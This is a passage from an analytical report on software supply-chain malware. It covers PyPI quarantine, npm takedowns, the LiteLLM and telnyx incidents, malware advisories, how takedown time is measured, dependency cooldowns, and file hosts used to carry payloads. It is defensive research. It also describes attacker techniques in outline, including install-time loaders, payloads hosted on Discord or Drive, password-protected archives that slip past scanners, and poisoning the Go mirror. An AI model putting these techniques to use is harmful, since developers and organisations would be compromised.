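| Quarantine the project | Nothing through the installer | Yes |
| Delete the project | Nothing from the registry | Rarely |
| Reserve the name | Nothing, or an empty placeholder | Yes |
| Suspend the account | Its existing uploads, unless the platform removes them too | Yes |
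| Block known malicious files | Anything the attacker has altered slightly | Yes |

Warning users about an upload or hiding it from search is suitable when the upload is only suspicious. These measures do little against confirmed malware, because nobody reads warnings during an automated build, and hiding exmaple-tables from search wouldn't protect a developer who types its name by mistake.

On PyPI, maintainers can withdraw a broken release by "yanking" it. Installers then skip the release unless somebody asks for that exact version, so projects that have pinned it keep working. Yanking is therefore not a safety measure against malware, because projects that have pinned a malicious release keep receiving it.

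When a registry deletes a package, someone else may be able to take its name. npm often prevents this by leaving a placeholder, which it calls a security holding package. Sonatype (2026) lists a batch of these from January 28, 2026, alongside the matching malware advisories. Reserving the name matters most in slopsquatting, because an AI model may keep recommending an invented name long after the malware is removed.

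Suspending accounts works best when staff can find all of an attacker's accounts. In May 2026 Microsoft (2026) traced dozens of malicious npm packages to one operator with three accounts, and the packages and accounts were removed after Microsoft told npm. But a determined attacker opens more accounts. *Contagious Interview Campaign Escalates With 67 Malicious npm Packages* (Boychenko, 2025) describes a North Korean group that Socket had exposed in June 2025. By mid-July the group had added 67 packages with a new loader, and 27 of them were still live when Boychenko wrote.

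A platform can also keep fingerprints of the malware it has removed and refuse matching files. This check takes very little compute, but npm may not apply it reliably. Aikido's *A Shai-Hulud npm payload came back 111 days later* describes a known worm payload that got past malware scanning when somebody republished it. If the file was unchanged, a list of fingerprints would have stopped it.

### PyPI's quarantine

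Before August 2024, PyPI's administrators dealt with malware mainly by removing the whole project from the database, and they often banned its name too. Staff can rebuild some deleted records, but PyPI describes the work as slow and tricky and reserves it for catastrophes. Reviewers therefore had to be sure a package was malicious before removing it, and people could keep installing it in the meantime.

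Quarantine lets staff act on a suspicion and finish checking later. A project moves through it as follows:

1. A project starts with no special status. Anyone can install it and the owner can change it.
2. An administrator, or now an automatic rule, puts the project in quarantine. PyPI drops it from the index that installers read, so pip can't find it. The owner can't change it, but the owner and outside researchers can see its status.
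3. If the project turns out to be harmless, an administrator clears it and people can install it again. PyPI records that it has left quarantine, and can put it back if new evidence appears.
4. If the project is malicious, an administrator deletes it.

PyPI made the controls simple enough to use from a phone at night. It also considered letting researchers download quarantined files through a separate channel, so they could study a campaign after its packages disappeared, but shelved the idea because the channel's access controls weren't ready.

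Administrators restored only one of the roughly 140 projects they had quarantined by December 2024, and deleted the rest. So they were probably fairly sure each time they quarantined a project, and the main benefit was speed. Being able to reverse a quarantine matters more now that software can freeze a project before a person reviews it.

### One bad release in a trusted project

In 2024, PyPI's quarantine froze a whole project. That suited an impostor such as exmaple-tables, but it also cut users of a hijacked library off from its good releases. PyPI saw this problem when it designed the feature, but postponed quarantine for single releases because it would add complexity for "a rare edge case".

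EconoTimes' *Compromised npm packages account for most exposure in study* reports on an analysis by the data company Databricks of about 5,400 malicious npm packages published between December 2025 and October 2026. Hijacked legitimate packages made up 7% of them but more than 99% of recorded download exposure. Download counts don't measure how many people were harmed. The study covers only npm, but legitimate packages on PyPI have been hijacked too, including LiteLLM and Telnyx.

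The axios attack, in which Microsoft (2026) counted two malicious versions, shows the advantage of removing only the bad releases. Once a registry removes them, new installs get the last good version. A project that recorded the exact bad version gets an error instead, which is a useful warning.

Staff may not know how many releases are malicious, or the attacker may publish another while they examine the first. A registry could stop all publishing to the project, hold every release from the past two weeks and leave the older ones available. This is safer on PyPI, which doesn't allow files to be added to a release after 14 days, so an attacker who got in yesterday can't have tampered with last year's version. It wouldn't help against a maintainer who had been planting malware for months, and staff would then have to freeze the whole project and accept the disruption.

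### What survives removal

Once a registry removes a package, people can no longer download it from there. The copies they already have are beyond its reach.

Malware that is already installed keeps running after a host takes it down. GitHub warns, in an advisory reproduced by the vulnerability database GCVE, that deleting a malicious package may not delete everything it installed. The attacker may also still control what remains. Unit 42 observed that on August 4, 2026, the operators of the ChainDrop worm moved its entire control network with a single transaction on the Ethereum blockchain, without having to update the malware on victims' machines. No host can delete a record from a public blockchain. The packages that Microsoft reported in May only surveyed the machines they reached, but their operator could switch on a full attack from his own server, so a company had to remove them even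 if it had found only reconnaissance.

Caches can still supply a package after the registry has deleted it. npm keeps downloaded packages on the developer's computer, and many companies run an internal mirror so that their builds don't depend on the public registry. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Ml-Toolkit-Ts package*, about a package that attackers hijacked in May 2026, therefore recommends clearing npm's cache as well as deleting the installed files.

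Public mirrors can also spread malicious content to people who never install anything. The mirror unpkg, for example, delivers individual files from npm packages to web browsers. The Hacker News' *24 npm Packages Abuse unpkg Mirrors to Host Fake Cloudflare CAPTCHA Pages* (2026) describes packages that attackers used as free web hosting. The pages imitated an "are you human?" check and could send visitors to a site the attacker chose. When npm deletes such a package, the mirrors have to delete their copies too. There seems to be no public measurement of how long they take.

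The design of Go's package system makes malware difficult to remove. Go developers publish from their own repositories, and a mirror run by Google stores each version when someone first requests it. The mirror may keep its copy even if the author deletes the repository, so that other people's programs still build. In 2025 Socket described how an attacker had exploited this. In 2021 the attacker published a backdoored imitation of the database library BoltDB, let the mirror store it, and then put clean code in the repository under the same version number. Anyone who inspected the repository saw nothing wrong, while the mirror kept delivering the back door for more than three years. Permanent copies do protect users from a maintainer who quietly changes an old release, but a registry built this way needs a procedure for removing malware from the mirror itself.

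On GitHub, other users may have made their own linked copies, called forks, of a malicious repository. Forks remain when GitHub deletes the original, so staff have to check them separately. Build images, the saved snapshots from which a company starts its servers, are harder to reach because only the company can find a malicious package in them. An image may contain a package that nobody has downloaded for months.

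Stolen credentials also keep working until someone cancels them. Unit 42 found 453 public GitHub repositories, across five accounts, that matched the way ChainDrop publishes stolen data. The repositories were gone by the time Unit 42 reported them, but anyone could have copied the contents first. A platform can at least search such repositories for its own tokens and cancel any it finds without waiting for the owners. Copied listings can also remain after a platform removes the malware, such as the 600 or more catalogue entries that pointed to FakeGit repositories. Each catalogue has to delete its own entries.

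### Malware advisories

A registry can't clean other people's computers, so it has to tell their owners what to look for. A malware advisory is a public, machine-readable record that a given package or version is malicious. GitLab's *MAL-2025-48992* (2025), a typical example, names an npm package, ties it to a known campaign, describes a payload that steals tokens and credentials, and links to the original research.

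AWS's *Amazon Inspector Security Research* describes how AWS produces advisories about malicious packages. Software flags a suspicious package, an analyst reviews it, and each confirmed case gets an identifier beginning with MAL. AWS then publishes the advisory in an open collection run by the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. A company's security tool compares the packages and versions installed on its machines with the advisories and raises an alert on a match. Some tools also refuse to install packages listed in the advisories.

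In May 2026 Twinkle, an AI agent that writes on the security researcher Matt Suiche's blog, examined OSV, an open database that gathers advisories from many sources. About 214,000 of the 219,201 npm entries (97%) concerned malicious packages, and most of the rest concerned accidental flaws in legitimate software. About 57% of the 20,072 PyPI entries concerned malicious packages. Twinkle sorted the entries by keyword, so the figures are approximate.

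One campaign probably inflates the npm count. AWS had identified 188,538 malicious npm packages by mid-May, and it links more than 150,000 to a scheme for farming cryptocurrency tokens. If each of those has its own entry, the malicious share would still be about 93% without them. Most of these entries have no CVE number, the standard identifier for software flaws, so a company that tracks only CVEs would miss nearly all of them.

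Coverage also depends on where researchers look. AWS had recorded 12 malicious PyPI packages by that date, all in the same week, although PyPI was receiving reports on more than 200 packages a month that spring.

### MALFEX and the gaps

Three of the eight malicious npm packages in the MALFEX campaign were still on npm on October 7, 2026. One of them, which dates from July 2024, accounts for 37,419 of the campaign's roughly 40,000 downloads. That is an average of about 45 a day, many of which may have come from scanners and mirrors. The Hacker News' *Eight Malicious npm Packages Downloaded 40,767 Times Deliver Overlord RAT and Stealer* (2026) attributes the campaign to one person, who apparently published four other packages as well.

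Some of the packages also had no advisory, according to eSecurity Planet's *Malicious npm Packages Hit 40,000 Downloads as Advisory Gaps Persist* (2026). A company that checked its software against the public databases would have received no alert about those packages, and might even have been reassured to find them still on npm.

One of the three surviving packages contains no payload but lists the most popular malicious package as a dependency, so anyone who installs it gets both. A reviewer who looked only at that package would find nothing wrong. Another did the downloading for a package that had already disappeared from npm. Registries and advisory writers therefore need to follow dependencies in both directions when they remove something. Staff should at least quarantine the four other packages, which nobody flagged, while examining them, since the same person appears to have published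 them.

Even when an advisory exists, it may come late. PkgRadar's *Flagged-first week 2026-W35* (2026), a digest from a company that sells a package scanner, claims that the company flagged 51% of one week's 216 malicious packages before the public advisory, in one case by 48 days. The digest is marketing, and its numbers are inconsistent, since it also attributes one warning sign to 6,458 of the same week's catches. But it gives advisory numbers for the longest delays, so anyone can check those. Advisories are good for finding malware that is already installed, and a dependency cooldown gives some protection until they are published.

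### A useful clean-up notice

Advisories can also contradict each other. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Error-Ex package* contains two about error-ex, a library that attackers hijacked in September 2025 along with debug and chalk. According to one, the code only tried to redirect cryptocurrency payments in the browser, and developers' machines and servers were unaffected. According to the other, any computer with the package installed is fully compromised and its owner should replace every key on it. Depending on which it read, a team with 200 such machines could reasonably expect almost no work or several days of it.

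The harsher version looks like stock text, because its sentence about replacing keys also appears in GitHub's 2020 advisory on an unrelated package. Stock text is sensible in the first hours, before anyone knows what the code does, but the publisher should replace it once someone finds out.

A notice for the fictitious exmaple-tables might read like this:

- Affected: every version of exmaple-tables, available on npm from 09:10 UTC on March 3 to 14:40 UTC on March 4.
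- When it runs: during installation with npm 11 or earlier, unless you have switched install scripts off.
- What it does: installs a separate program that steals browser passwords, cloud keys and npm tokens. Uninstalling the package does not remove that program.
- Where to look: project files that record exact versions, npm caches, internal mirrors and build images. A project that no longer uses the package may have used it on March 3.
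- What to do: disconnect the machine, cancel its credentials from a different computer, then reinstall the system and clear the caches.
- Still unknown: whether the attacker has used any stolen npm token. Next update by 18:00 UTC on March 5.

The order of the clean-up steps matters because the thief can also steal new keys created on a machine that is still infected. Notifying users is difficult because people can install a public package without an account, so the registry usually can't tell who installed it. The registry can email the maintainers of packages that depend on the malicious one, but everyone else has to rely on advisories and news reports.

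### Appeals and wrongful blocks

Platforms have published little about how often they block harmless projects or how this affects the owners. Suppose npm wrongly froze the real example-tables, which has a million downloads a week, for two days. About 290,000 downloads would fail or use a cached copy. The maintainer couldn't publish a security fix during that time, and some users would switch permanently to another library. If npm deleted the project instead, she might also lose her release history and the package name.

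PyPI's early practice was fairly considerate. By December 2024 it had contacted more than 20 owners to explain which rule they had broken and how to fix the problem. But quarantine stops owners from changing their projects, so an owner who made an honest mistake needs an administrator's help to correct it. A better arrangement would let the owner submit a corrected release that stays hidden until somebody approves it.

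Whatever the law requires, a fair appeal starts with the service telling the maintainer why it blocked her project, including which file and lines caused the block. ClawHub already shares scan results, which is a good start. The maintainer also needs a way to reply without using her frozen account, and someone who didn't make the original decision should decide the appeal. Services should review appeals from popular projects first, because mistakes there affect the most people.

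If a maintainer wins her appeal, the platform that raised the false alarm should withdraw its malware advisory when it restores the project, and tell the databases that copied it. These may include OSV and commercial databases, and companies' scanners will go on blocking her package until each database removes the advisory.

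## Measuring takedown time

Platforms usually report how fast they act after being told about malware. Exposure time, which runs from the upload of a malicious file until users can no longer get it, is a better measure because users are at risk from the start. The two measures can differ by hours for a hijacked library and by years for a little-known package that imitates another.

### When the clock starts and stops

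Six events can mark the start or end of a measurement: the upload, the first detection by anyone, the first report to the platform, the quarantine, the removal and the malware advisory. These events can be far apart, as they were in the attack on LiteLLM, a Python library that connects programs to AI models. On March 24, 2026, attackers published two versions of the library that stole passwords and keys.

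| Event | Time (UTC) | Time since upload |
|---|---|---|
| First malicious version uploaded | 10:39 | |
| First detection | perhaps 11:13 | 34 minutes |
| First report to PyPI | 11:58 | 1 hour 19 minutes |
| Quarantine | 13:11 | 2 hours 32 minutes |
| Bad versions withdrawn, quarantine lifted | by 20:15 | under 10 hours |

PyPI published the intervals up to the quarantine, and LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives the upload time. The last row comes from FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). The detection time is a guess. FutureSearch says it reported the attack first, and its engineer emailed PyPI about 45 minutes after starting to investigate a frozen laptop. If PyPI counts that email as the first report, the investigation began around 11:13. The engineer may not have detected the attack by then, since Claude at first attributed the freeze to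 its own processes.

Takedown time depends on whether the count starts when malware is uploaded or when the host is alerted. According to the blog post *Dependency cooldowns*, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a build tool for JavaScript projects, on npm at 22:32 UTC on August 26, 2025. Somebody alerted npm at 02:44 the next day, and npm removed the versions within an hour, but by then users had been exposed for about four to five hours.

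Detection alone doesn't stop an attack. Patch Day Alert notes that in the axios attack, Socket flagged the malicious dependency within six minutes, but the attackers still published the poisoned axios release 15 minutes later.

The end of a takedown is just as hard to define, because one service can remove a file while another still delivers it. Bae and Yagemann (2026), in *Beyond Takedown*, traced a campaign that copied legitimate Go modules (Go's term for packages) and added a hidden downloader. They found 2,289 malicious versions. Of those whose GitHub repositories had disappeared, at least 99.4% were still available from Google's mirror, which most Go developers install from. Measuring only GitHub's removal time would therefore understate how long developers were exposed. Google's Go team dealt with 1,377 versions after Bae and Yagemann reported them.

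Measuring takedown time to the publication of an advisory adds a further delay, which varies by database. *IntelliRadar* (2024) describes a tool that collects reports of malicious packages from public sources. The tool recorded 8,719 malicious npm packages earlier than the security company Snyk's database did, 6,340 of them by more than 100 days. Some of that gap may come from databases adding old cases in bulk. Statutory deadlines also depend on when counting starts.

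### LiteLLM and telnyx

PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious LiteLLM versions in 2 hours and 32 minutes, or about 780 a minute. Outsiders can check the total in PyPI's public download log, where HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) found 102,293 downloads of one version and 16,846 of the other, a total of 119,139.

LiteLLM normally has 15 to 20 million installs a week, which PyPI averages to about 1,700 a minute. The malicious versions were downloaded at about 46% of that rate, and PyPI concludes that 40–50% of installs were unpinned, meaning that they fetched the newest version. This estimate is rough because mirrors and security scanners also download packages without running them, and because Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) puts normal downloads at 3.4 million a day, which would lower the share to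 about a third. Even so, between a third and half of LiteLLM installs seem to have fetched code that was at most two and a half hours old.

The packages that depend on LiteLLM were even more permissive. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* counted 2,337 of them on PyPI, of which 2,054 (88%) allowed the malicious versions. Most set only a minimum version, and another 383 set an upper limit too high to exclude them. The share of installs was lower partly because an application can fix exact versions even when the libraries it uses do not.

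Three days later the same thing happened to another library, telnyx. The first report came 1 hour 45 minutes after the upload, and the quarantine followed 1 hour 57 minutes after that, for an exposure time of 3 hours 42 minutes. The quarantine was automatic, but it took 45 minutes longer after the first report than LiteLLM's because it could not trigger until the reports carried enough weight.

In both attacks, about half of the exposure time had passed before PyPI received any report. Even if PyPI had blocked each library as soon as the first report arrived, it would have cut the exposure time only by about half.

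### Why some accounts say 40 minutes

LiteLLM's notice gives the exposure as about 40 minutes. FutureSearch's follow-up gives 46 minutes, with a quarantine at 11:25 and 46,996 downloads. These figures still circulate but are almost certainly wrong, because PyPI's intervals place the first report of the attack half an hour after 11:25.

The download log also suggests that the project stayed available for more than 46 minutes. FutureSearch and HiddenLayer both used the log, but HiddenLayer counted about 72,000 more downloads over the whole period than FutureSearch counted in the first 46 minutes. People could not have downloaded those extra copies if PyPI had already quarantined the project. Snyk's estimate of about three hours is much closer to PyPI's.

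The error matters to anyone checking whether the attack reached them. LiteLLM's notice includes community-written scripts that search a company's build records for the malicious versions. By default they stop at 12:44 UTC, 27 minutes before the quarantine. Downloads averaged about 680 a minute after the first 46 minutes, so roughly 18,000 would fall in those 27 minutes. The same notice warns users about any install up to 16:00, which is the safer advice.

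### What the platforms publish

PyPI has the best public record. It says it processed more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025, handled 66% of them within four hours and 92% within 24, and took at most four days. So at least 160 reports took longer than a day. These figures appear to count from when a package was reported, so they don't include how long it had been up before then. By this measure, LiteLLM and telnyx would both count as fast cases.

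PyPI's older figures need the same care. *PyPI Slashes Malware Response Time* (Gooding, 2024) reports that over 90% of issues since August 2023 were resolved within 24 hours, close to the 2025 figure. PyPI gave a "handle time" of under a minute for most of those cases, but that covers only the work of its staff. It leaves out how long a package was stealing passwords before the review, which could be a year.

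GitHub doesn't seem to publish comparable statistics for npm or for its repositories. Its review of the year's supply-chain attacks (GitHub, 2026) lists 11 security changes but gives no takedown times. GitHub took about six weeks to handle the two copied repositories that a developer reported, but this is one case and may not be typical. For Hugging Face, the times for individual incidents again depend on whether they are measured from the report or the upload. It removed the nullifAI models within 24 hours of a report, whereas the Android spyware stayed up for more than a month after its upload.

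Some published times don't specify a starting point. Patch Day Alert reports that PyPI responded in 42 minutes to an April 2026 attack on the machine-learning library PyTorch Lightning, but doesn't say when the 42 minutes began.

### How long malicious packages last

Researchers' measurements of takedown time differ widely. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructs 12 attacks on npm and PyPI from 2018 to 2026 that used a maintainer's stolen credentials. The 41 malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours, and none with a known removal time stayed up for more than two and a half days. Only 17 of the removal times are exact, and 20 are upper limits, so the true median may be shorter.

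*Backstabber's Knife Collection* (2020) found that malicious packages were available for 209 days on average before anyone reported them publicly, with a median of 67 days and a maximum of 1,216. *Towards Measuring Supply Chain Attacks on Package Managers for Interpreted Languages* (2020) found 339 malicious packages on PyPI, npm and RubyGems. About 20% had been available for more than 400 days and had over 1,000 downloads each.

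Platforms have become faster since 2020, but that explains only part of the difference. Santos-Grueiro studied hijackings prominent enough for somebody to write them up, and popular packages have many people watching them. The older studies included impostors that hardly anyone looked at. The studies also used different end points. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* measured exposure up to the advisory, which produced an exposure time of minus one day in one case. A maintainer had bundled a copy of a package already known to be infected, so the advisory came before the upload.

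*An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem* (2023) found that 72% of malicious packages lingered long after discovery. Some copies also survive on mirrors because certain mirroring tools may not pass on deletions.

Santos-Grueiro also looked at 4,229 malicious versions of previously legitimate npm packages. Of these, 76% had an advisory within a day of publication, 83% within seven days and 90% within 30. More than 400 took longer than a month. Advisories often appear after the removal, so many of these versions were probably offline sooner.

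### Why averages mislead

If a registry removes 100 malicious packages in a month, 98 of them after two hours each and the other two after two years, the median exposure time is two hours and the mean is almost 15 days. Neither figure describes the registry well, because the median doesn't reflect the two failures and no package was exposed for anything close to the mean.

Average takedown times leave out malware that nobody has found yet. This gives registries an incentive not to search their old packages thoroughly, because finding malware that has been up for a long time will raise their average and make them look slower than registries that never search.

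Malicious packages that stay up for a long time can collect many downloads. Toda and Mori mention a package that stole credentials for Amazon's cloud and stayed on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024, collecting 37,100 downloads. One old package accounts for nearly all the downloads in the MALFEX campaign on npm. But LiteLLM's malicious versions passed 37,100 downloads in well under an hour. A hijacked popular library does most of its damage before a registry can reasonably react. At the average download rate of the first 46 minutes, a quarantine ten minutes after the upload would still have allowed about 10,000 downloads.

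Scanning before release also complicates the statistics. If npm blocks a package during its five-minute hold, the exposure time is zero. Including thousands of such cases would make the average very low even if nothing had improved for the packages that get through, so blocked packages belong in a separate count.

### Waiting three days

Registries can't always take down malicious packages within minutes, so users need some protection in the meantime. A dependency cooldown provides it by delaying the installation of new releases, which gives the registry time to remove malicious ones.

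Suppose a developer has set a three-day cooldown and installs LiteLLM at noon UTC on March 24. The installer ignores everything published after noon on March 21. The two malicious versions are 81 and 68 minutes old, so the installer skips both and installs the newest release from before the cut-off. The first malicious version would have become eligible at 10:39 on March 27, more than 69 hours after PyPI quarantined it.

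Santos-Grueiro calculates that a strict one-day cooldown would have kept out 36 of his 41 malicious releases. A three-day cooldown would have kept out 40, as would a seven-day one, because none of those 40 lasted longer than two and a half days. The removal time of the remaining release is unknown. The developer William Woodruff had earlier looked at ten prominent attacks. *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) reports that in eight of them, the attackers had less than a week before somebody discovered the attack. LWN, a news site about free software, lists among the ten the XZ backdoor, for which an attacker spent a long time winning a maintainer's trust.

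A cooldown delays urgent patches. If example-tables fixes a flaw on Monday morning that attackers are already exploiting, the same developer gets the fix on Thursday morning. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, and its competitor Renovate therefore exempt security updates by default, and pip users can override the setting for a single install. But the automatic exemption only works if somebody has marked the release as a security fix. If a maintainer fixes a flaw without saying so, everyone with a three-day cooldown stays exposed for three more days.

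Few projects chose a cooldown while it was optional. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular repositories that used Dependabot and found that 135, about 9%, had adopted a cooldown by the end of April 2026. Most of the general delays were seven days. Warnings from security-checking tools prompted 43 of the 75 adoptions made purely for security, which suggests that many maintainers act on such warnings.

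In July 2026 GitHub gave Dependabot a default three-day cooldown, which will probably achieve more than years of advice. pnpm, an alternative installer for npm packages, now has a one-day default, but it accepts a newer release if no older one fits, unless users set the cooldown themselves. As of late 2026, Go and PHP's Composer had no built-in cooldown.

*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that cooldowns rely on other people to install a release first and get hacked. The LiteLLM case supports this objection. A bug in the malware made computers freeze, and a victim investigated and reported it. If everyone had waited three days to install the release, that victim's laptop would not have frozen until the third day. But security companies also scan new releases without needing victims, and reports from PyPI's trusted reporters triggered the telnyx quarantine. If everyone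 used cooldowns, they would be safe only to the extent that such scanning works, so it would be more important for registries to open their new releases to outside researchers.

A cooldown also needs a reliable way to measure a release's age. For GitHub Actions, the reusable components of build workflows, Dependabot counts from the date of the underlying code change rather than the release date, so code written 100 days ago and released yesterday passes a seven-day cooldown.

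### Lock files and install scripts

A lock file records the exact version of every package a project uses, including indirect dependencies, and a checksum of each file. Developers whose lock files predated the LiteLLM attack got the old version unless they regenerated the lock file that morning. LiteLLM's official server image was unaffected because its build also used fixed versions. PyPI warns that the popular command "pip freeze" doesn't produce a real lock file, since it records versions without checksums.

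Pinning only the direct dependencies gives much less protection. *Pinning Is Futile* (2025) found it ineffective, and possibly harmful, in npm projects with large dependency trees, since most of the code comes from packages further down. Lock files protect only the project that has them, so people who install a library get whatever versions its published requirements allow, even if its author uses a lock file.

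npm 12's block on unapproved install scripts tackles a later step, when the malware is already on the machine but has not run. Before that release, Socket notes, almost every worm and password stealer that had hit npm since late 2025 ran during installation. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) explains that the block covers the automatic compiling of components written in languages such as C++, even when a package has no explicit install script. Otherwise attackers could have moved their code there. GitHub also switched off dependencies that come straight from a Git repository or a web address, unless the developer allows them.

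Approving install scripts takes some work. A developer can list the blocked scripts with one command, approve those she trusts and save the approvals with the project so that her colleagues don't have to do the same. Patch Day Alert estimates that about 2.2% of npm packages, or 33,000, have install scripts, so most projects should have a short list. The risk is that people approve everything to make an error go away.

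Python has no equivalent switch, and the LiteLLM attack shows why one would be harder to design. One malicious version ran only when a program loaded LiteLLM's server component. The other, with 86% of the downloads, included a file that Python runs every time it starts, so the malware could run even if the victim never used LiteLLM. Download counts therefore can't be read as victim counts, and two attacks with equal downloads can do very different amounts of harm.

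### The numbers a platform should publish

A platform that wants outsiders to judge its speed could publish seven numbers each year, with the same definitions every time.

| Number | What outsiders can't see without it |
|---|---|
| Median, 90th-percentile and longest exposure time | How long malware was up before anyone reported it |
| Time from first report to block | Whether the delay lay with the platform or with detection |
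| Share of malware that the platform found itself, before and after release | How much it relies on outside researchers |
| Downloads during exposure, without known mirrors and scanners | Whether a few short incidents did most of the damage |
| Malicious files that were over 30 days old when found | Whether it searches its older packages |
| Time from block to advisory | How long affected users went without a warning |
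| Wrongful blocks and the time to reverse them | Whether it gained speed by blocking too much |

Exposure times should be reported separately for hijacked packages and for packages that were malicious from the start. In a combined figure, a large number of obscure impostor packages would hide the hijacking of a widely used one such as LiteLLM.

This shouldn't be a heavy burden, even for PyPI, which has one full-time safety engineer. A registry already stores the time of each upload, report and quarantine, so software can calculate most of the table. Downloads are harder to count because scanners don't always identify themselves, so a platform should explain its method. The count of wrongful blocks will always be too low because it includes only those that owners appeal. GitHub has far more staff than PyPI and runs the registry with the most malware, so its failure to publish takedown times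 is the hardest to excuse.

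## File-sharing and chat services as malware hosts

When a registry deletes a malicious package, the payload may stay online, because attackers often store it elsewhere. The loader in exmaple-tables, the fictitious impostor package, has to fetch its second program from a web address. Attackers often host such programs on a cloud drive, a chat app's attachment store, a free file host or a paste site, where anyone can post text.

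### Why attackers use general services

Attackers can store malware on Google Drive or the chat service Discord without paying for a server. Companies already trust these services' addresses, whereas security software tends to distrust an address it has never seen before. According to Intel 471's *How Discord Is Abused for Cybercrime*, organisations often let all Discord traffic through, and Discord creates a direct download link for an uploaded file. Nobody has to approve the file before the link works. Connections to these services are encrypted, so a company that doesn't decrypt its employees' traffic can see that someone contacted Google Drive, but not which file they downloaded.

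Companies can rarely block a whole file-sharing or chat service, because their own staff use it. According to urlhaus-filter, a free blocklist, software that blocks entire domains won't stop malware on well-known ones such as Dropbox and Google Docs.

Some attackers spread one operation over several services. Check Point Research's *From Trust to Threat* (2025) describes a campaign that delivered its payloads and sent out stolen data only through GitHub, Bitbucket (another repository host), Pastebin (a paste site) and Discord, so no single company could have removed all of it. Microsoft investigated a malicious advertising campaign that kept most of its early files on GitHub, with one payload on Discord and another on Dropbox.

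Paste sites often hold only a short text, such as the current address of the attacker's server. Cloudflare, which carries and protects web traffic, reports that machines infected by one group check such pages regularly for new addresses, so if the group loses a server, it only has to edit the page to direct them to another.

### What a service can do

Like a registry, a file host can refuse uploads that match a list of known malware fingerprints and recheck its stored files whenever the list grows. Any such list would have lagged behind the Android spyware on Hugging Face, whose operators uploaded a new build every 15 minutes.

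Scanning the contents catches more, provided the scanner can read them. *The Growing Abuse of GitHub and GitLab in Phishing Campaigns* (Malimban, 2026) describes attackers who upload malware in password-protected archives and put the password in the phishing email, so the host's scanner can't open the file. Some archive passwords are easy to guess, though. A list from URLhaus (2025), a public database of addresses that serve malware, labels three archives on the free file host Catbox as having the password 123. A host could at least try the most common passwords.

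A host can also refuse all programs. Mertens (2025), in *More Free File Sharing Services Abuse*, points out that Windows programs should not be available on Catbox. Yet he collected 612 Catbox download links from malware samples before giving up on the "constant flood", and at least 130 of the files were Windows programs, libraries or drivers. Several of the most common links ended in the usual extensions for libraries and drivers, so Catbox apparently wasn't refusing those types even by file extension.

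End-to-end encryption, in which only the sender and recipient hold the keys, prevents a service from matching or scanning files on its own servers. The service can still limit accounts that contact many strangers and act on reports from recipients, but victims may not realise there is anything to report. The FBI's *Update on Government of Iran Cyber Actors' Deployment of Telegram C2* describes Iranian state hackers who approached dissidents and journalists through services including WhatsApp, which is end-to-end encrypted. The hackers offered technical help, and some victims then ran malware that looked like an ordinary program installer.

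File-sharing services can inspect private files more easily than outsiders can. Microsoft has seen attackers share files on SharePoint, OneDrive and Dropbox with restricted access or view-only settings. Email filters and researchers that follow the links may be unable to examine the files, so the services can't rely on outsiders to report them. These campaigns mostly lead to email fraud, but the same settings could hide malware meant for one person from outsiders.

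A service can also make its links less useful to a loader by requiring visitors to sign in or click through a warning page. This delays a person by a few seconds, but a simple loader receives a web page instead of its payload. The method works even when the service can't read the file. It also breaks legitimate programs that rely on direct links, so a service might apply it only to new accounts or to files it couldn't scan.

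Suspending repeat abusers doesn't require reading files either, but it has the same weakness as on npm. Sophos' *Malware increasingly targets Discord for abuse* notes that someone caught by Discord can abandon the account and open another.

European law doesn't allow governments to impose a general duty to monitor uploads, so hosts do much of this checking by choice.

### Which services carry the most malware

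URLhaus, which the malware-tracking projects abuse.ch and Spamhaus run together, would be the natural source for ranking these services by how much malware they host, but its *Statistics* page shows only a notice that the figures are currently unavailable. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, URLhaus had shared about 3.8 million malware addresses and sent more than four million takedown notices. Its records also depend on what people find and submit, so a service that researchers watch closely will look worse than one they ignore.

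Netskope, a company that filters business web traffic, measures the share of organisations whose staff encounter malware on a service each month. Between October 2024 and October 2025, GitHub had the highest share, at 12%, followed by OneDrive at 10% and Google Drive at 5.8%. In Europe, GitHub overtook OneDrive and reached 16% (Netskope, 2025), but in India, Netskope found that OneDrive ranked first, at 12%, compared with 9.5% for GitHub.

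These figures come from Netskope's customers, so they leave out most home users. They also count an organisation once whether it encountered one malicious file or a thousand. GitHub's rank is partly due to hacking tools that security teams use legitimately. A service that nearly every company uses will also rank high even if very little of its content is malicious.

*Threat Actors Abuse Trust in Cloud Collaboration Platforms*, by the phishing-analysis company Cofense, ranks Dropbox first among abused document hosts in 2024, with 25.5% of the total, but Dropbox isn't in Netskope's top three. Cofense sees the links that attackers email to people. It misses most payloads for malicious packages because the links that loaders fetch by themselves never appear in an email.

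Cofense's figures suggest that abuse of repository hosts is growing. Malimban reports that 45% of the phishing campaigns that used GitHub or GitLab between 2021 and 2025 took place in 2025. GitHub accounted for 95% of these campaigns, but only 42% delivered malware. The rest used fake login pages.

A fourth count covers whole networks. *topDNS Report Monthly Analysis for ISPs February 2026* (2026), from the German internet industry association eco, counted about 9.6 million malware addresses in the year to January 2026 on the 50 networks with the most malicious addresses. This shows which network operators need to act, but it doesn't separate a cloud drive's addresses from the others on its owner's network.

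Judging by these counts, office workers encounter malware on GitHub and OneDrive more often than on other trusted services, but nobody has published a comparable ranking of where loaders get their payloads.

### How quickly services act

URLhaus publishes a record for each address, which usually shows when it complained to the host. The table covers four Google Drive files from 2026.

| URLhaus listed the file on | Time from listing to offline | Time from complaint to offline |
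|---|---|---|
| March 25 | 1 day 13 hours | 21 minutes |
| June 12 | 1 day 9 hours | 9 hours |
| June 22 | 17 days 4 hours | 5 hours |
| July 24 | 4 days 12 hours | 48 hours |

URLhaus (2026) dates its complaint about the third file to July 9, 17 days after the listing, so Google's failure was less serious than it appears. URLhaus also took a day and a half to complain in March, and almost a day to complain about the file from June 12. The delay after the complaint reached two days only in July, and URLhaus rated that takedown time "Bad".

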